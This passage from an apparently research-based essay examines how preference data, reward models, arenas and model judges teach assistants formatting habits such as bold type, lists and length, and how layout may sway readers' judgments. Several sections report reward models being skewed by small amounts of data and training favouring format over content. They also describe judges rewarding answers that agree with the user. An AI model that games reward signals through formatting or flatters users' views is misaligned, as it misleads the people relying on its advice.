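Real training may stop well short of these figures, and real answers rarely differ only in bold type. But the figures show how an assistant could use bold in nearly everything it writes even though four in ten raters would prefer it didn't.

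Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, gave an early demonstration that a small amount of preference data can make a reward model favour a format. They removed every example containing a list from a set of preference data and trained a reward model on the rest. It had almost no preference, choosing the version of an answer with a list 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which an answer with a list was preferred to the same answer without one. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, or no more than about 100 pairs, the reward model chose lists 71.5% of the time. At 0.7%, it chose them 77.5% of the time. When pairs favouring bold type made up 0.7% of the data, it chose bold 88% of the time, up from 57.5%.

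The researchers used reward models like these to train small assistants, which then produced more bold type and lists, even when the reward model had received no added pairs. These habits became stronger when the assistant kept writing fresh answers for scoring during training. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model can change its format more easily than it can improve its content.

Filtering the data was a poor remedy. Deleting every pair that contained bold type or a list removed 57% of the data and made the reward model perform worse. Separating the score for format from the score for quality worked better.

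### What people vote for

Arenas are websites where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Their votes are the largest public record of what people like in an assistant's answer. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced style control, a statistical adjustment that estimates how people would rank models if length and formatting were equal. It adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

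P(A wins) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Here, s is a model's strength, each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature of style, and each γ is the weight that voters give that feature. For length, z is the difference in length divided by the combined length, so it is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the small pieces of text that models produce) and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

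The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rank. Length had the largest weight, and headings, bold type and lists mattered much less.

Arenas now routinely adjust for style, and the most detailed recent analysis gives bold type a bigger part. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They analysed 137,113 comparisons between 116 models and took into account which model wrote each answer. This is how much the odds of winning rose with each feature, per standard deviation of the difference between the two answers:

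| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headings | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% (not significant) | 2.4% |

Apart from the one for code blocks, the estimates shrink from left to right because the features usually occur together. A long answer tends to have more headings, more lists and more bold type, so a model that looks only at lists credits them with some of the appeal of everything else. (The last column uses 127,092 comparisons, since the language measures were missing for some answers.)

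A 19% rise in the odds would increase an answer's chance of winning only from 50% to 54%, and an 11% rise would increase it to 53%. In the fullest version, length raised the odds by 8.3% and a varied vocabulary by 16.8%.

Bold type seems to have had the largest effect on subjects where an implied judgment matters most. In a version of the analysis that put the overall increase at 22.3%, bold type raised the odds by 63.7% for questions about politics and government, 43.9% for law and 36.0% for health, but only 15.0% for education. Some of these groups are small, so the exact order is unreliable. When the researchers grouped requests by task instead, the increase was largest for advice, at 38.9%.

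Bold type also raised the odds much less in longer conversations, by 7.4% when people voted after several exchanges compared with 30.1% after one. Perhaps people rely on bold type less once they know more about the two models, although the people who kept talking may have differed from those who stopped after one exchange.

### Length and the appearance of balance

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed ratings from PRISM, a project that asked people around the world for their opinions of AI answers in late 2023. In each conversation, up to four models answered the same opening message, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. The reanalysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers.

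Among answers to the same message, ratings were 5.56 points higher for each standard deviation of extra length. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.93 points higher, and language typical of refusals with ratings 2.14 points lower. The increase associated with length was 1.68 points larger in conversations about controversial topics.

Participants also described the answer they had liked best. They perceived answers that were longer than the alternatives as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. The link between length and perceived viewpoints was weak, at 0.09 standard deviations, but it was about as strong as the link for phrases that signal different viewpoints, at 0.08. A long answer may well include more views, but a reader could also mistake a detailed account of one side for a range of views.

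These results come from short answers, with a median of 57 words, where extra length probably adds something useful. The typical answer on Compar:IA was several times longer. Zilinskas and colleagues found that length raised the odds of winning there by 44.6% among the shorter answers but only 6.3% among the longer ones.

Some people want shorter answers. Chen and colleagues searched participants' comments for requests about length and found that 24% had asked for longer answers at least once and 7% for shorter ones, though the search missed many indirect requests. People who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. If a company pools everyone's ratings into one reward model, the majority's preference determines the usual answer length for everyone.

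### Whether the preferred answers are just better

These figures don't show that adding bold type or words to an answer would make people like it more. Longer answers may win because they are more complete, and a model that understands a question well may also organise its answer well. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right.

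The Compar:IA data fit either explanation. Models that used more formatting had higher ratings before any adjustment, with a correlation of 0.60. If formatting merely distracted voters, removing its influence should bring the rankings closer to tests of ability that don't use votes. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven such tests, and the adjusted ranking agreed slightly less with every test than the unadjusted one did. The differences were too small to be conclusive, but they don't support the idea that style control reveals a model's true ability.

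Comparing answers with the same content but different formatting would settle the matter, and Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) came close to doing this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that one version had a list and the other didn't. In their example, one version gives benefits of exercise in a sentence ("better heart health, stronger bones, and improved mood"), and the other puts them in a numbered list. Three people judged each of 100 pairs. They chose the version with the list most of the time, about as often as reward models did.

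People seem to like lists for their own sake, at least when judging two answers side by side. The study's instructions may have exaggerated this preference, because they told participants to pay close attention to both content and formatting. Someone reading a single answer gets no such reminder and has nothing to compare the answer with.

### How model judges differ from people

Developers also use language models as judges because they are faster and cheaper than people. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five of them on pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, four judges chose the Markdown answer between 73% and 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. Two human annotators chose it for 57% of the pairs on average.

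Soumik concludes that the four judges are biased, but two annotators is a very small sample, and one of them was Soumik. One chose Markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. A third annotator picked the first answer every time, so Soumik excluded those responses. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may behave differently.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used more people and found a smaller gap. For lists, reward models' choices differed from people's on only about 15% of pairs. When the researchers retrained the reward models to score lists lower, this mismatch increased slightly. Lowering a reward model's scores for a format can therefore make them match people's preferences less closely.

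The evidence that model judges differ from people is stronger for bold type. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six model judges with the votes of people on Chatbot Arena. All six gave more weight to bold type than people did, and less to length. Zhang and colleagues had also found that GPT-4 favored bold type and lists more than people did, but in their study it favored length more as well. The findings on length may conflict because model judges differ from one another. In Soumik's tests, Llama and the Gemini models preferred padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred concise ones.

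Some of the models' preference for Markdown may be reasonable, since headings and lists help more in a set of instructions than in a poem. Soumik found the preference strongest for factual, mathematical and coding questions and weakest for creative writing, where Claude Sonnet 4 showed none. It becomes a problem if training extends formatting that suits technical answers to questions like whether to move away from one's parents.

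### Training text, instructions and screens

Besides ratings, these habits come from the text that a model learns from before its training as an assistant, much of which contains Markdown. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) lists some likely sources of this Markdown, including the software site GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Nobody outside the companies that train the models knows what share of the training text is Markdown.

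Freeburg tested a small Llama model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. It produced 28 pieces of Markdown in ten samples. Later training could therefore build on an existing tendency to use Markdown, although ten samples from one model are thin evidence. The model's training text might also have included answers by earlier chatbots, in which case the human ratings used to train those chatbots could have influenced it indirectly.

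Instructions can override the habit almost completely. Freeburg asked twelve models from five companies for essays on everyday topics, with and without a request for plain paragraphs. The request removed all visible Markdown from eleven of the models' essays and nearly all of it from the twelfth's. A company can therefore change the look of every answer with a few words in its standing instructions. Anthropic, for example, has a rule against bullet points in refusals. A reader can infer that rule from a refusal in plain paragraphs, but not how firmly the assistant is refusing.

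Companies also adjust a model's style during training. Freeburg writes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has acknowledged that the company changed how often ChatGPT uses em dashes in response to users' preferences. A company can presumably change how often a model uses bold type too, and users may have no way of telling that a change in emphasis came from a product decision.

An answer's formatting also depends on what the app asks for and how it displays the result. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an arena inside a chat app that displays Markdown as formatted text. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often returned answers without Markdown when the app requested them directly, and they tended to rank lower. Adjusting for Markdown alone moved o3 from ninth place to fifth, but adjusting for length and loading time as well put it back in ninth. The same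 model can therefore look plain in one app and heavily formatted in another.

### What a habitual format can tell a reader

If an assistant would use a format whatever the facts were, the format is no evidence of how the assistant assessed them, as in the earlier Bayes' rule example. Readers may still respond to the format, as people did to wording they knew a computer had picked at random.

A habit can determine one aspect of the format and leave another free. If training has taught an assistant to bold something in every answer, the presence of bold type in its answer about the job is uninformative, but its choice of phrase could still reflect what matters in this case. If it bolds only "about a month's pay", it may have treated the cost as important, or it may have bolded the phrase because writers often bold amounts of money.

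Rewarding length could even make two options look more evenly matched than they are. For example, an assistant might have three good reasons for someone to move and one good reason to stay. Longer answers are likely to score higher, so training might encourage it to add two weak reasons to stay, such as the trouble of changing dentists. The reader would then see three reasons on each side and infer that the decision is close. Nobody intended this, and each rater may have had a sensible reason to prefer the longer answer.

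An experimenter could tell a habit from an assessment by changing the facts. They could ask about the same job with a pay rise of 2%, then 20%, then 60%, and record where the pay appears, how many words it gets and whether it is bold. If none of this changes, the form is a habit. If the pay moves to the top as the rise gets larger, the order carries information, and a reader would be right to use it. The arena studies don't show which is true, because they record how much formatting an answer has and not which side or fact it emphasises.

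### Training can also instil a real lean

Not everything about an assistant's form is accidental. The same process that rewards bold type can reward bold type on one side of an argument. If raters slightly prefer answers that lead with personal freedom, a reward model can learn that preference, and training can turn it into a consistent lean. The audit of political essays found such patterns in all eight models it tested, but didn't establish their cause. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that a few examples can shift a reward model's formatting preferences, and there is no obvious reason why shifting its preferences about emphasis would take many more.

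Noticing such a lean can help a reader predict which side the assistant's next answer will favour. But the lean is weak evidence about which side deserves to be favoured, because it may only reflect the average taste of the people who supplied the ratings. An assistant that opens its answers on cannabis, guns and homeschooling with freedom might do so whatever the evidence on each issue.

Formatting could also favour the user's own opinion. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to agree more with an opinion in the user's question. Model judges chose the more agreeable version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. An assistant trained on such judgments might learn to emphasise whatever the user already believes. Someone who writes "I'm thinking of moving, it's a great opportunity" would then see the reasons to move first and in bold, and could mistake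 their own enthusiasm for independent advice. The study tested the content of answers, not their formatting, so this effect remains only a possibility.

Companies have some reason to train models not to favor one side, and those that publish rules about balance say they do. This training also rewards some answers over others, so it can create a habit of its own. If graders reward equal treatment of both sides on contested questions, the easiest way for a model to earn the reward may be to use two matching columns, even when the evidence is stronger on one side.

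## Experiments on people who read assistants' answers

The formatting habits an assistant learns in training matter to users only if they affect what users infer, remember or choose. Votes for longer answers or answers with more bold text don't measure these effects, and neither do approval ratings of balanced answers. Several recent experiments measure whether assistants change people's minds, but most varied the assistant's arguments, so they are only indirect evidence about formatting.

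*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) sorts the features of persuasive text into content, structure and style, and warns that it is hard in practice to produce texts that differ only in how persuasive they are.

### Changing what the assistant argues

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published two experiments on biased writing assistants in *Science Advances* in 2026. They had 2,582 people write short essays on debatable topics. Some wrote unaided, while others saw suggestions for how to continue from an AI model that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example from an essay on whether the death penalty should be illegal. When a participant typed "In my view", the model suggested saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional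 ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

People who saw AI autocomplete suggestions as they wrote ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). This happened even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift (*AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Scientific American).

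This is influence through content. The people who wrote unaided saw none of the model's arguments, so comparing them with the others can't show whether presentation mattered. The first experiment, on standardised tests in education, allows a slightly better comparison, because some people read the model's arguments as a list before they started writing. Their views moved less than the views of people who saw the arguments as suggestions while typing. The way people encounter an argument may therefore affect how far it moves them. But the two groups also differed in when they saw the arguments and whether they wrote alongside the model, and these differences are much bigger than the difference between bullets and a paragraph.

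In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), Wise, Zhou and colleagues asked 336 participants to rate whether the United States should cut or raise defence spending, before and after exchanging at least six messages with a chatbot. One chatbot was neutral, one favoured a cut and one favoured an increase. The researchers describe all three as giving the same accurate budget information and differing only in how they appealed to people's values.

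The researchers instructed one chatbot to "persuasively convince the user" to decrease the budget, another to do the same for an increase, and the third to avoid persuading anyone. The first talked about moving money to education and healthcare, and the second about how a strong defence supports the economy, so the chatbots differed in content as well as wording. The instructions didn't mention layout, and each chatbot wrote its replies during the conversation, so the layout could have varied from one participant to the next.

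These were the average changes on the eight-point scale:

| Chatbot | Change in support for defence spending |
|---|---|
| Favouring a cut | −0.44 |
| Neutral | −0.25 |
| Favouring an increase | +0.18 |

Only the chatbot that favoured an increase had a significantly different effect from the neutral one. People who talked to the neutral chatbot also moved towards a cut, and the extra movement among those whose chatbot argued for a cut could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The study lost 178 of the 514 people it recruited, for reasons that included connection errors and people sending too few messages. That could have biased the comparison if one chatbot discouraged more people than another.

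Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which a chatbot that opposed people's values strengthened their original view, but the evidence for this is less convincing. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot favouring a cut, 12 moved towards higher spending, but so did 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral one. Among liberals, 11% moved towards a cut after talking to the chatbot that favoured an increase, compared with 13% after talking to the neutral one.

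### Same arguments, different lengths

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, came closer to keeping the content constant. They asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to imagine a city that needs a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and an assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. Every version of the assistant used the same prewritten arguments and template of a one-sentence answer, three bullets and a closing sentence.

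The versions differed in two ways. Some were contextualised, which means that they explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. Some were warm, with greetings, praise and emoji. The table gives the average fall in people's confidence in the experts, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| Not contextualised | 11.5 | 4.0 |
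| Contextualised | 4.4 | 8.2 |

The plainest assistant was the most persuasive. Either addition on its own weakened it, and the two together brought back most of the effect.

Contextualising also made the answers easier to read and about 21 words longer, up from 97 or 98. When the researchers added answer length to their statistical model, the effect of contextualising alone was no longer significant (p rose from 0.033 to 0.31). Adding readability instead had the same result. The effect of warmth alone remained significant after adjusting for length but not after adjusting for readability, and the interaction between the two cues remained significant after every adjustment.

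Neither length nor readability predicted how far people's confidence fell, so the extra words may not have caused the drop. But contextualised answers were nearly always longer, which left too few answers of equal length to separate the effect of context from the effect of length. Writing answers of the same length from the start, as the researchers recommend for future work, would be better than adjusting for length afterwards.

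*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The longer explanations also contained more information, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of length.

In the flood experiment, the versions of the assistant differed in their effect on people's confidence, but not detectably in their effect on decisions. With each version, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant.

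### Same words, with and without colour

The closest thing to a fixed-content comparison tested coloured highlights. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models answer problems in areas such as arithmetic and logic, and highlight the facts that came from the question. They then gave 63 people a limited time to judge whether answers were correct, with the highlights removed from some of the answers.

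With highlights, people took about 47 seconds per answer instead of 62. They were better at recognising correct answers but also more likely to believe wrong ones. Readers may have taken the colour as a sign that the model had checked its facts, or may have looked at the highlighted parts and skimmed the rest.

This isolates form well, although the matching colours carry a little information about where each fact came from. But the participants judged whether an answer was correct, not which option it favoured. Highlighting a number in an arithmetic problem is also very different from putting "a close friend" in bold.

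Other changes to the display are harder to separate from content. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) describes an experiment in which some people saw colours that indicated how uncertain each statement was. These colours add a claim to the answer. Another group saw AI answers laid out like a Google result and was also told, falsely, that AI hadn't written them. Any difference in their trust could come from the layout or from the supposed author.

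No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied the bullets, headings or order of an assistant's answer while keeping its claims fixed, then asked readers what the assistant favoured. Bharadwaj and colleagues made a good start by rewriting answers with and without lists, but their participants only said which version was better.

### Lists and order elsewhere

Arguments between people provide some evidence about lists. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark any reply that changes their mind. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each pair responding to a single post, with one reply that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't.

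Replies with formatting such as bullets or numbered lists did slightly better, with an odds ratio of 1.06, equivalent to about a 51% chance of success instead of 50%. This difference just missed statistical significance. Length was much more strongly associated with success, with an odds ratio of 1.46. Neither figure shows cause and effect, because the replies' writers chose how to format them.

The closest recent figure on the effect of order comes from a shopping experiment. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 30 people each make 50 choices between pairs of products, as a human baseline for their study of AI agents, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. People were 4 percentage points more likely to choose a product if they saw it first, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. Their 9.4-point preference for the cheaper product wasn't significant either, though shoppers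 presumably care about price, so the baseline was too small to rule out a modest order effect. The result also may not apply to assistants' answers, because product pages aren't advice.

### A test with the job decision

The six considerations about the job in another city would do for the missing experiment. Participants would imagine facing the decision, and each would read one answer. The answers would differ in three features:

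| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Symmetry | Three bullets for each side; three for moving and one for staying; one for moving and three for staying |
| Order | Moving first; staying first |
| Space | Equal; more words for moving; more words for staying |

Crossing the features means using every combination, which gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 answers. Researchers could then estimate the effect of each feature separately and see whether one feature changes the effect of another, as happened with warmth and contextualising.

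Experimenters could easily change the symmetry between an answer's two sides without changing the words, by running one side's three sentences together in a single bullet instead of giving each its own. Changing the order is nearly as easy, provided that no sentence starts with "but" or refers back to an earlier one.

The space given to each side is harder to vary without changing the content. One way is to use wordier sentences. "The new job pays more" could become "Your pay would be higher in the new job than it is in your present one", which makes the same claim in 16 words instead of five. A separate group of readers could check that the long and short versions mean the same thing. If lengthening either side adds the same number of words, an answer that gives more space to moving will be as long as one that gives more to staying, so comparing the two avoids the flood experiment's problem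 with total length. Long-winded sentences are duller to read, though, so some of the apparent effect of space could be an effect of style.

The reasons to move may be more or less attractive than the reasons to stay, but that shouldn't bias the results, because each side gets each treatment equally often.

The experimenters would measure three outcomes. The first is the judgment that readers attribute to the assistant. Measuring it takes two questions: which option the assistant thinks is better, and how close it thinks the decision is. Both are needed because a reader who answers "neither" to the first question could mean that the assistant rates the options equally or that it has no view, and because matching bullets may mainly affect answers to the second question.

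Next, readers would say whether they would take the job and how sure they are. The experimenters would ask about confidence because it changed in the flood experiment without a detectable change in decisions. Finally, after a few minutes on an unrelated task, readers would list every consideration they remembered, and the experimenters would count how many came from each side. They could also check whether readers recalled points that weren't in the answer.

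Question order also matters, because asking participants what the assistant favours could make them think about it for the first time, which might influence their own choice. Half of the participants should therefore make their own choice first.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that half of the readers would choose to move, and that putting moving first changes this by 4 percentage points, as in the shopping study. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold of significance, each group needs about

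(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.04² = 2,450 people

The two orders would therefore take 4,900 people. Symmetry and space have three versions each, so the same precision would take 7,350 people for each. Measuring the judgments that readers attribute to the assistant might take far fewer people if form affects those judgments more strongly. This seems likely, since readers can form an impression of the assistant's view without giving up any of their own.

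### Why the reader's choice is a separate question

In experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, AI suggestions shifted people's views, yet about three quarters of the people who got the suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Asking participants only whether the assistant seemed biased would have missed most of its influence.

Readers can also notice an answer's lean and resist it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT, in conversations meant to correct people's misconceptions about economics, was less persuasive when it seemed politically biased. Such resistance could completely hide an effect of formatting.

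Suppose that listing moving first leads 300 of 1,000 readers to think the assistant favours moving. Of those, 50 who would otherwise have stayed choose to move because they think the assistant advises it, and another 50 who would have moved choose to stay because they dislike being pushed. The total number who choose to move doesn't change, so someone who measured only choices would conclude that the order made no difference, even though 300 readers inferred a judgment from it.

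Measuring what readers remember can help explain why their choices change. If readers who see moving first choose it more often and remember more of its advantages, but don't think the assistant prefers it, the cause is more likely to be attention or memory. If they remember both sides equally well and think the assistant prefers moving, they are more likely to be influenced by the preference they infer. Analyzing only readers who remembered all six considerations would lose the benefit of random assignment, because the layout may have affected who remembered them all.

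An imaginary job is also an imperfect test, because participants have to imagine the friend and the pay rise, and some have no parents to live near. The experimenters could ask people several weeks earlier how much they value money, security and family, much as Williams-Ceci and colleagues recorded opinions beforehand in their second experiment. That would show whether form mainly affects people with no strong initial preference. Recruiting people who are actually deciding whether to move for work would be better still, although finding 4,900 of them would be expensive.

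## Choosing a format that matches the intended judgment

An assistant has to choose some format for every answer, though nobody has yet tested exactly how readers interpret these formats. Doctors, encyclopedia editors, broadcasters and election officials have had to choose formats that convey the judgments they intend for decades, and their rules are a useful starting point.

### Patient decision aids

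A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website for people choosing between treatments when the best choice depends partly on what they care about. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) require an aid to show the good and bad features of each option in equal detail. The standard's examples concern form, such as similar fonts, a similar order and the same way of presenting statistics. The rule protects patients from absorbing the developer's preference before they have worked out their own.

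The evidence behind it is limited. *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids* (Abhyankar et al., 2013) reviewed 40 articles for the IPDAS group. Only ten had assessed whether a particular aid was balanced, all by asking its users. When aids displayed the options side by side, between 70% and 96% of users called them balanced. That is encouraging, but users can still be swayed by an aid they consider balanced.

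The order of information can sway readers. Ubel and colleagues (2010), in *Testing whether decision aids introduce cognitive biases*, gave 663 women at high risk of breast cancer an aid about tamoxifen, a drug that lowers that risk but has side effects. Women who read about the drug's risks first viewed it more favorably than women who read about its benefits first, so the information they read last had more influence. The effect disappeared among women who also learned about the other health risks they faced, which gave them something to compare the drug's risks with. Providing such a comparison may be a better remedy than searching for a perfect order.

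### Wikipedia's due weight

Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires articles to represent each significant view in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, which editors call due weight. The number of editors or members of the public who hold a view doesn't count. OpenAI, by contrast, tells its assistant to consider a view's "acceptance" without specifying whose acceptance counts. A Wikipedia article may omit a view held by a tiny minority. The article on the Earth, for example, doesn't discuss modern believers in a flat Earth, although they have their own article.

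Under the policy, an editor can give a view too much weight through the amount of text, the level of detail, the view's placement, what appears next to it, or the choice of pictures.

It also warns against dividing an article into sections by viewpoint. The article can become a back-and-forth between supporters and opponents, and readers may take the main text as established fact and anything under "Criticism" as doubtful. Editors therefore try to put a criticism next to the thing it criticises, so that people who read only one section see both. The same reasoning counts against columns of pros and cons. In the job example, the cost of moving would go beside the higher pay rather than in a separate list of reasons to stay.

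### Broadcasters and voter guides

British broadcasters have a duty of "due impartiality". Ofcom, the regulator, defines "due" as appropriate to the subject and the programme, and says broadcasters needn't divide their time equally between all views. Under the BBC's guidelines, impartiality is more than a simple balance between opposing sides, and it doesn't require neutrality about basic democratic principles such as the right to vote. In 2018 the BBC told its journalists that they didn't need to include outright deniers of climate change. It compared including them to inviting someone to deny that Manchester United had won 2–0 the previous Saturday.

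Ofcom also lets broadcasters achieve impartiality over a series, so one programme can favour one side if another makes up for it. This wouldn't work for an assistant, because the person who gets the slanted answer never sees the answer that balances it.

Voter guides use stricter rules. For each statewide ballot measure, California gives each side 500 words for an argument and 250 for a rebuttal, and the argument in favour always comes first. Officials can't change the length or order to help one side, and the order doesn't reflect their opinions. But if coming first is an advantage, supporters of a measure always get it. The state avoids this problem with candidates' names by using a lottery to order them.

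Every page of arguments carries a notice that these are the authors' opinions and that no official agency has checked them for accuracy. A separate analysis by a nonpartisan state office explains what the measure would do. An assistant has to present the arguments and explain the measure in one answer, so its readers can't easily tell the advocates' case from the assistant's assessment.

Equal length limits don't guarantee equal space, either. Oregon sets the same limit for every argument but prints an argument from anyone who pays a fee or collects enough signatures, so one side can fill many more pages than the other. An assistant can create the same imbalance by giving one side more bullets, even if all the bullets are the same length.

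### What developers ask of their assistants

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules about style and about balance, but mostly keep the two separate. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) lists "Seek the truth together" and "Use appropriate style" as separate principles, and describes the purpose of the second as clarity and usability.

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI asks for "judicious" use of bold type and bulleted lists, to help people scan an answer. It also tells the assistant to answer a question directly before explaining, rather than list facts, and to avoid excessive hedging, such as "there's no one-size-fits-all solution", which users may find condescending. On topics with several perspectives, the assistant should give the strongest arguments for each position. OpenAI has updated the document twice since then, but the only change related to formatting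 or balance in its summaries is a clarification about questions that contain a false premise.

OpenAI's approved answer about taxing the wealthy shows how hard it is to balance the form of an answer. It gives each side one paragraph, with 54 words in favour and 64 against. The second paragraph begins with "However", which tends to give what follows more weight. But the first paragraph states flatly that higher taxes "can generate significant revenue", while much of the second reports what "opponents suggest" might happen. These cues favour opposite sides and may cancel out, though OpenAI doesn't comment on either.

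OpenAI also protects balance more strongly than style. In its explanation of the Model Spec, it writes that defaults such as tone and style can shift with the context, but that objectivity can change only if someone explicitly asks. Layout can affect both. An assistant that stops using bullets because the user writes casually makes a harmless change of style, but if it keeps the bullets for one side of an issue and reduces the other to a sentence, it changes the balance without being asked.

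The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and product updates give some idea of where they have fallen short. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a February update to GPT-5.2 Instant made it put the most important information first more reliably in advice and how-to answers, and a May update to GPT-5.5 Instant reduced "overly long or bullet-heavy responses". Putting the most important information first helps someone with a leaking pipe, but it also gives readers good reason to treat the order of an answer as a ranking. They may keep doing so when they ask about a contested moral question such as abortion.

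In its standing instructions for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to use the minimum formatting needed for clarity. Claude should use lists only when someone asks for them or when the content has enough parts that a list makes it clearer. It should keep caveats brief and spend most of the answer on the main point. If someone asks for the case for a political or ethical position, Claude should present it as the case its defenders would make, then end with opposing views or disputes about the facts, even if it agrees with the position.

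The last rule gives the opposing side the final word regardless of the merits, so readers shouldn't take that ending as a sign of Claude's opinion, though some probably will.

In its 2025 account of political bias, Anthropic describes several traits it has trained into Claude, one of which is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Even if Claude never stated an opinion, a patient reader could identify a lean if most of its answers opened with the same side's arguments.

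### When equal depth conflicts with the evidence

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a principle from Claude's constitution that Claude should treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and analytical rigour. This principle works well for disputes about values, but many political positions also depend on facts.

Suppose one person asks Claude to argue that fraud often decides American elections and another asks it to argue that fraud rarely does. The second position has far more evidence behind it. Anthropic's instructions for grading such pairs make the problem worse by telling graders to look for similar "strength of evidence" in the two answers. A model could make the answers match only by exaggerating the evidence for the first position or leaving out some of the evidence for the second, either of which would be dishonest.

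Anthropic's other rules reduce the conflict. Claude should stay factually accurate on every topic and try to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". That implies it needn't represent several perspectives where a consensus exists. OpenAI's rule of proportional attention avoids the problem differently.

A sensible reading is that the assistant should look equally hard for the best case in both requests and write it up equally clearly. If it finds ten good studies for one position and one weak study for the other, the two answers should look different.

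### Matching the form to the question

An assistant could first check whether evidence can answer the question. If only part of the question is factual, the assistant should separate that part from the rest.

For a settled question, the conclusion should come first, in words. Asked whether vaccines cause autism, an assistant might write:

> No. Large studies in several countries have found no link between vaccines and autism. The idea spread after a 1998 paper about 12 children, which the journal later retracted.

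The discredited claim gets one sentence, which explains where it came from and why it failed. Two columns would have given it half the page. But how much space a claim should get depends on the question as well as the evidence. Someone who asks what the 1998 paper claimed needs several paragraphs about it, just as Wikipedia gives flat-Earth belief its own article. The answer should still make clear that the paper was wrong. If someone asks for both sides, a sentence saying which side the evidence supports will usually make the answer less misleading, though experimental results differ on how much.

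On a contested question, each side should get a similar level of detail, the same kind of heading, and the arguments its supporters would recognise as their best, though not necessarily the same number of words. Readers may infer from matching columns that the arguments are equally good, so the assistant can add a sentence explaining the layout, such as "I've given both sides similar space because this is a dispute about values, not because I think the arguments are equally good."

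A personal choice is different because only one person's values count. The assistant can connect each consideration to something the person might care about, and it can ask what they do care about. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes rules in which the assistant is "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker". The assistant would often ask clarifying questions before giving advice, but it would give a recommendation if the user wants one and has supplied enough context.

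OpenAI is more cautious, at least about romance. In its example, a user asks, "I'm not sure I like him anymore. Should I break up with him?" The approved reply says that only the user can decide and asks what has changed. OpenAI counts a reply that begins "Honestly? Yes" as a violation because it answers for the user. That reply would be wrong under both approaches, since two sentences are hardly enough context. The approaches might lead to different replies if the user had described the relationship for an hour and then asked for a straight answer.

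If the assistant has a view and is free to give it, it should state the view in words and give its reasons. Readers can question a statement such as "I'd stay" more easily than a bold phrase or an unusually long column. Declining to give an opinion but implying one through the layout seems worse than either stating the opinion or staying neutral.

### The job answer, rewritten

In the original example, the assistant knows six facts about the job and nothing about the person's priorities. An answer that treats it as a personal choice might read:

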